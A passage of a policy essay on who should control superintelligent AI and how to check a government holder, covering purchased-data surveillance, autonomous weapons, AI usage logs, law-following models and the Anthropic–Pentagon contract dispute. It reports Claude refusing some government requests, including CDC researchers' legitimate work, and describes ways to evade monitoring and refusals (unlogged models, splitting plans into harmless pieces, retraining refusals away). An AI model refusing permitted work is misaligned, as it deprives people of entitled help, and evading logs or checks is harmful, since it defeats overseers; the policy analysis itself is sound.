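If the ban held, it would solve more problems than the other arrangements, because no ruler could use a superintelligence against his citizens and no thief could steal one. Miotti admits that the necessary equipment could become too easy to hide within a few years. After that, the first secret project to succeed would face no system of comparable strength, which is the worst version of exclusive access. A government that doubted the inspections would have a motive to start its own secret project.

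A ban also leaves open who should hold the strongest models it permits, which can already read a nation's messages. Campaigners for a ban therefore need one of the other arrangements as well. Several companies under common rules would fit most easily with a ban, because the inspectors would already be watching their data centres.

### The five arrangements compared

The table scores each arrangement on four dangers, assuming it works roughly as its supporters intend. "Good" means that it deals with most of the danger, and "poor" means that it leaves people exposed or makes things worse. The racing column covers whether developers could stop when a model looked unsafe without falling too far behind their rivals. These scores are judgements, and some depend on facts that nobody yet knows. For instance, wide access would score better on misuse if defences against engineered viruses and hacking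 improved quickly, and a shared project would score "good" in the last two columns if China joined.

| Arrangement | Misuse by private people | Abuse by the holder | Safety under racing | Exposure to hostile states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies under rules | Fair: companies can monitor and ban users, but the most careless one sets the risk | Fair: customers can leave, but one government can command every company | Fair: common rules make caution cheaper, if somebody enforces them | Fair: a lead of some months, with several sets of weights to steal |
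| One national project | Good: few people can use the strongest systems | Poor: the state holds the systems and also writes the rules | Fair: no domestic race, but rivals may speed up | Good: pooled chips and heavy security, though it invites sabotage |
| Project shared by several states | Good: members control all access | Fair: members watch one another, but the host could seize it | Fair: ends the race among members only | Fair: strong allies, slow decisions and more people who could leak |
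| Wide access | Poor: anyone can remove the safeguards | Good: nobody can withdraw the models, though owners of many chips gain most | Poor: nobody can recall a model that proves unsafe | Poor: rivals get every published model the same day |
| No holder | Good: criminals can't obtain what nobody has built | Fair: no superintelligence to abuse, but inspectors gain power | Good: nobody has to keep up, while the ban holds | Fair: safe if inspections work, disastrous if a rival cheats unseen |

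## What could keep a government holder in check

Under any of the five arrangements, a government could end up controlling the strongest AI. Constitutions already limit how governments may use their power, but the people who wrote them assumed that human officials would do the watching, fighting and paperwork.

### Why the old checks weaken

American law mostly controls how the state obtains information. Police need a warrant to search a house or tap a phone, but any officer may read a public post or follow a car for an afternoon. The law sets few limits on what officials may infer from information they already hold, and AI has made those inferences easier to draw.

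Secrecy made it hard for legislators to supervise intelligence agencies even before AI. In March 2013 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that it was collecting their phone records in bulk. A secret court had approved the programme since 2006, and some senators knew about it but could not tell the public. These formal checks did little until the leak, after which Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

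AI makes this supervision harder. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that legislatures often can't see what agencies are doing and lack the capacity to understand it. AI companies often can't fill this gap because their government contracts forbid them to keep any data about how officials use their models. Forethought adds that large bureaucracies have always slowed leaders down and AI could remove this friction. It would also remove some of the people who might refuse an order or, like Snowden, tell the public about it.

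### Data the state can buy

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, such as a court order. But it does not stop them from selling many of those records to private data brokers, or the brokers from reselling them to the government. Many phone apps also sell their users' locations. This loophole predates AI, but Amodei wants Congress to close it because AI makes mass analysis of the data far more revealing.

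The courts have not settled whether agencies need a warrant for personal data they buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that police normally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's past locations. That case concerned data police had demanded, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. Secret purchases are also hard to challenge, since people rarely know that an agency has bought their data. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was watching them.

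In April 2024, the US House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it, and the loophole was still open when Amodei wrote in June 2026.

A determined government could get round even a good version of this law. A broker could analyse the data and sell a conclusion, such as a list of people likely to attend a protest, without handing over any location records. An agency could also ask a friendly foreign service to buy the data, or use records that people gave to other parts of their own government. The law would therefore have to cover the sale of conclusions drawn from the data and transfers between agencies and governments, as well as purchases of records.

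### Limits on autonomous force

The main US rule on fully autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, and Forethought points out that the department could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose models in the military, although such a model might one day command battalions.

The ban on domestic use that Amodei wants would ideally cover the police as well as the army. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the army's role in law enforcement, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops to suppress a rebellion, so the ban would need to apply even when a president invokes it. A president could still have one soldier approve hundreds of targets an hour and say that the weapons were not fully autonomous. A good law would have to specify how much time and information a person needs to approve a target.

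Amodei also suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. Its designers would have to decide what happens when a weapon loses contact with the panel. If the weapon stops, an enemy can disable it by jamming the signal, but if it keeps operating, someone planning a coup only has to cut the link to escape the panel's control. One solution is to make weapons that lose contact stop inside the country and keep operating abroad. Geofencing, which restricts a machine to a defined area, could do this, but an enemy might then shut down weapons abroad by faking satellite navigation signals that place them inside the country.

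Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, or requiring several people to authorise its use. Suppose three officials must approve, and each has a 20 per cent chance of going along with an unlawful order. If they decide independently, there is a 0.8 per cent chance that all three agree. But if a president appoints all three for their loyalty, their agreement could be close to certain. At least one of them should therefore be appointed by someone else, such as Congress or the courts.

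### Logs that outsiders can read

An AI system can record every instruction it receives and every step it takes, which no army or police force could do with its staff. Forethought proposes requiring agencies to log their use of AI and making the logs federal records, which officials may not legally destroy at will. Software would flag suspicious entries to a court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI used for national security.

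Inspectors need software to flag suspicious tasks because they can't read all the logs. Suppose an agency's AI handles a million tasks a day, 50 of them unlawful, and inspectors can read the logs of 200. If they chose at random, they would find an unlawful task about once in 100 days. If software flagged 80 per cent of the unlawful tasks and 0.1 per cent of the others, it would flag 40 unlawful tasks and about 1,000 lawful ones each day. Inspectors who read 200 of these would find seven or eight unlawful tasks a day. That is accurate enough for inspection, because a mistaken flag takes only a few minutes to check and doesn't lead to an arrest.

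The agency must not be able to edit the log. It could send the court a digital fingerprint of each day's entries, which would reveal nothing about their content but would no longer match if anyone later changed a word. The fingerprints would not show whether the agency had left something out of the log. Officials who planned something illegal would use a system with no log, perhaps an open-weight model on their own machines, so inspectors would also have to know where the government's chips were.

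Records can help outsiders if a law gives them a right to request them. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, commissioned Project Meridian, a panel on future weapons whose leaders include Elon Musk. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups sued on 2 November under a law that requires many federal advisory committees to be open. Three weeks later a judge ordered the Pentagon and its contractor to preserve emails, texts, drafts and meeting notes. The groups have not won their case, and nobody has had to publish anything yet, but the evidence should still exist if the groups win. They could sue because they knew the panel existed, but outsiders might not know about a classified programme.

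### Comparable AI for courts, legislators and citizens

A committee that has the logs still needs AI to make sense of them. Forethought wants more technical training and custom tools for lawmakers and judges, and would bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. An overseer probably does not need a better model than the agency has, because checking a finished decision against the law is usually easier than making it, and the overseer can spend days reviewing a decision the agency may have made in seconds. But if an agency uses a model that can mislead an older one, inspectors will need the newer model too.

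Who supplies the overseers' AI also matters. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal bodies, agreed to provide a government version of Claude to all three branches. In February 2026 the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform within hours of a presidential order. A court or committee that gets its AI through the executive could lose it if the president falls out with the supplier. Congress could avoid this by making its own contracts, preferably with more than one company.

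Amodei would extend the principle to the public by giving anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulator's fine, the right to AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that action. He suggests basing this on existing rights to due process and legal representation. Where prosecutors use a commercial model, this may cost little more than a subscription and a lawyer who knows how to use the model.

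The phrase "in that action" leaves room for evasion. Police could use a powerful model to find a suspect, then rebuild the case from ordinary evidence and never mention the model. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration was training agents to hide the origin of tips this way. The right would have to cover the investigation as well as the trial, and prosecutors would have to disclose which systems they had used. It would still not protect people whom the state watches but never charges.

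### No exclusive access for one office

Exclusive access is most dangerous when a single office has it. If the NSA and the president's staff were the only people able to use a new model, no other official could tell what it made possible. A law could bar any agency from using a model in operations until a second body that answers to someone else has the same access. That body might be an inspector general, who investigates an agency from inside, or a team with security clearances at the Government Accountability Office. For a government-led AI project, Forethought suggests a board representing several interests, outside audits, and clauses that end the project's powers unless legislators renew them.

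The obvious way around this is to replace the second body's staff. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A team that answers to Congress would be harder for a president to remove. The agency could still deny the team security clearances or claim that its members lack a "need to know", so the law would have to guarantee the team access.

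### Models that refuse unlawful orders

AI systems that replace government officials could perhaps refuse orders, as some of those officials might have. Under a proposal called law-following AI, developers would train the government's systems to obey the law even when instructed to break it. Forethought lists the questions that supporters still have to answer, including which laws such a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one. A narrower rule would only forbid AI systems to help overthrow the constitutional order.

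The narrow rule is more promising. Lawyers disagree about whether many searches are legal, and a model that refused whenever it had doubts would be useless, but few lawyers would defend ordering troops to stop a legislature from voting. However, a model usually has only the information its users give it, and plotters could claim that the building was full of terrorists. They could also divide the plan into harmless-looking pieces, as the hackers who misused Claude did. Some orders could require a court's digital signature, which a model could check without relying on its user's word.

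A government that holds a model's weights could train away the model's refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model, or choose a more obedient model. Independent testers could detect this if they could compare the model in use with the one they approved. Training a model to refuse also gives its developers influence over the state, since somebody has to write the rules for what it refuses. Forethought wants broad public support for a small set of limits, which would be better than leaving a company's staff to choose them.

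### Limits in company contracts

A company can refuse to sell its AI for certain purposes, and Anthropic tried this with the US Defense Department. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

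That autumn the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security, or treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide it without the restrictions.

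Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for purely civilian work. Yet on 4 March a senior defence official sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

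The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. Section 3252, the law before her, concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes.

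On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other label by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), and the majority held that the law does not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

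Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the broader ban, but the department may keep Claude out of its own contracts. It planned to move its classified work to other models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

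Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. Judge Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos in April. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could now use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service.

The terms that OpenAI reached with the department look similar to the ones Anthropic wanted, but the limit on autonomous weapons is weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract wording that OpenAI published when it made the deal in February allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the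 AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department can loosen this limit by changing its own policy. Hegseth had told Anthropic that none of his many other suppliers had ever raised its concerns.

Even a strict contract would have been hard to enforce. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The company would have learned of a breach only from a leak, and its remedy would have been to sue a customer that could classify the evidence. Its real power was to refuse the sale, which matters little if a competitor is willing to sell a model almost as good.

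Forethought suggests that AI researchers at different companies could jointly refuse certain kinds of work, which would make it harder for a government to replace one reluctant supplier with another. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, whose founders had worked on the atomic bomb and supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Employees of OpenAI and Google have filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

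### Whether a company may limit a government

The government's case is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology reserving control over lawful military uses. The department said a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives, and the court accepted that Claude had refused some government requests. In one case, Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic later fixed the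 problem.

This is a strong argument against letting companies supervise operations. A mission might depend on software from ten suppliers, and commanders could not work under ten sets of moral rules. It would also be wrong for a chief executive to decide which wars a democracy may fight. Amodei did not claim that right, and said the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Anthropic's two limits deserve separate answers. Its refusal on autonomous weapons rested partly on knowledge of its own product, much as a lift manufacturer may say that a lift cannot safely carry 20 people. That reason will weaken as models become more reliable. Its refusal on surveillance was more political. Claude is already good at reading messages, and the company worried that the law had fallen behind. An elected body should decide whether to allow such surveillance, but allowing "all lawful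 uses" leaves the decision largely to the department's own lawyers, in secret. Congress, which is elected, has never voted to let the army analyse purchased data about everyone in the country. The democratic argument therefore supports legislation at least as much as it supports the defence secretary.

Until Congress legislates, a company should be free to refuse a sale, and the government should be free to buy elsewhere. The danger is in the government punishing companies that refuse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection could also be labeled a supply chain risk. In a brief to the appeals court, 17 former national security officials warned that developers will avoid safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to that label, according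 to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The ruling could also affect law-following AI. The majority worried that Anthropic's training might make Claude refuse a task the department wanted done. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would also refuse tasks it classified as unlawful, even if the department considered them lawful. Developers would be safer if Congress required such training, because the department could hardly call a company a risk for obeying the law.

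### What the checks would cost against hostile states

Forethought concedes that safeguards may slow the government's adoption of AI, and that there is no point protecting a democracy that loses to foreign competitors. The checks differ greatly in how much they would harm defence against other states, as judged in the last column of the table.

| Check | Who would apply it | How a government could get round it | Cost in speed and secrecy |
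|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders for purchased data | Judges | Buy conclusions, or use records it already holds | Low, if data on foreigners abroad stays exempt |
| Ban on autonomous force at home | Congress and the courts | Put a person nominally in charge | Very low, since armies could still use the weapons abroad |
| Off switch held by a court or panel | Judges or reviewers | Cut the link or build a second system | Low at home, high in foreign combat |
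| Logs with automatic flags | The GAO, courts and committees | Use a system with no log | Almost no delay, but the logs would attract spies |
| Comparable AI for overseers | Congress | Refuse clearances or block the supplier | Very low |
| Comparable AI for citizens | Courts | Hide the AI used in the investigation | Low, except for classified systems |
| No exclusive access for one office | A second body outside the agency's control | Replace its staff | Low, with a few more people who could leak |
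| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Developers and testers | Retrain or replace the model | High if it refuses wrongly in combat, low if the rule is narrow |
| Limits in contracts | The supplier | Buy from a competitor or punish the company | Low if the terms are clear in advance |

Most of the checks that do little to hamper military operations apply at home or after the event. A ban on autonomous weapons in American cities does not restrict a commander in the Pacific, and auditing a missile defence system's logs a week later does not delay its response. An off switch or a broad duty to refuse hampers operations more because it interrupts a decision while it is being made. That is justified in domestic policing, where a delay of a few minutes is usually tolerable, but much harder to justify in air defence.

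Secrecy is a more serious objection to logs than speed is. A central archive of everything an intelligence agency has asked its AI would be one of the most valuable things a rival could steal. Agencies could store the logs separately and give overseers only the flagged entries, although a thief who got those would still learn which operations were most sensitive.

Congress could start soon by adding provisions to the defence and intelligence authorisation bills it passes almost every year, which Forethought thinks is easier than passing a separate law. Bigger reforms have tended to follow scandals. For example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 came after a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed years of spying on Americans. A scandal can lead to reform only if somebody finds out what happened, which is a reason to begin with logs and with protection for officials who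 report abuses to Congress.
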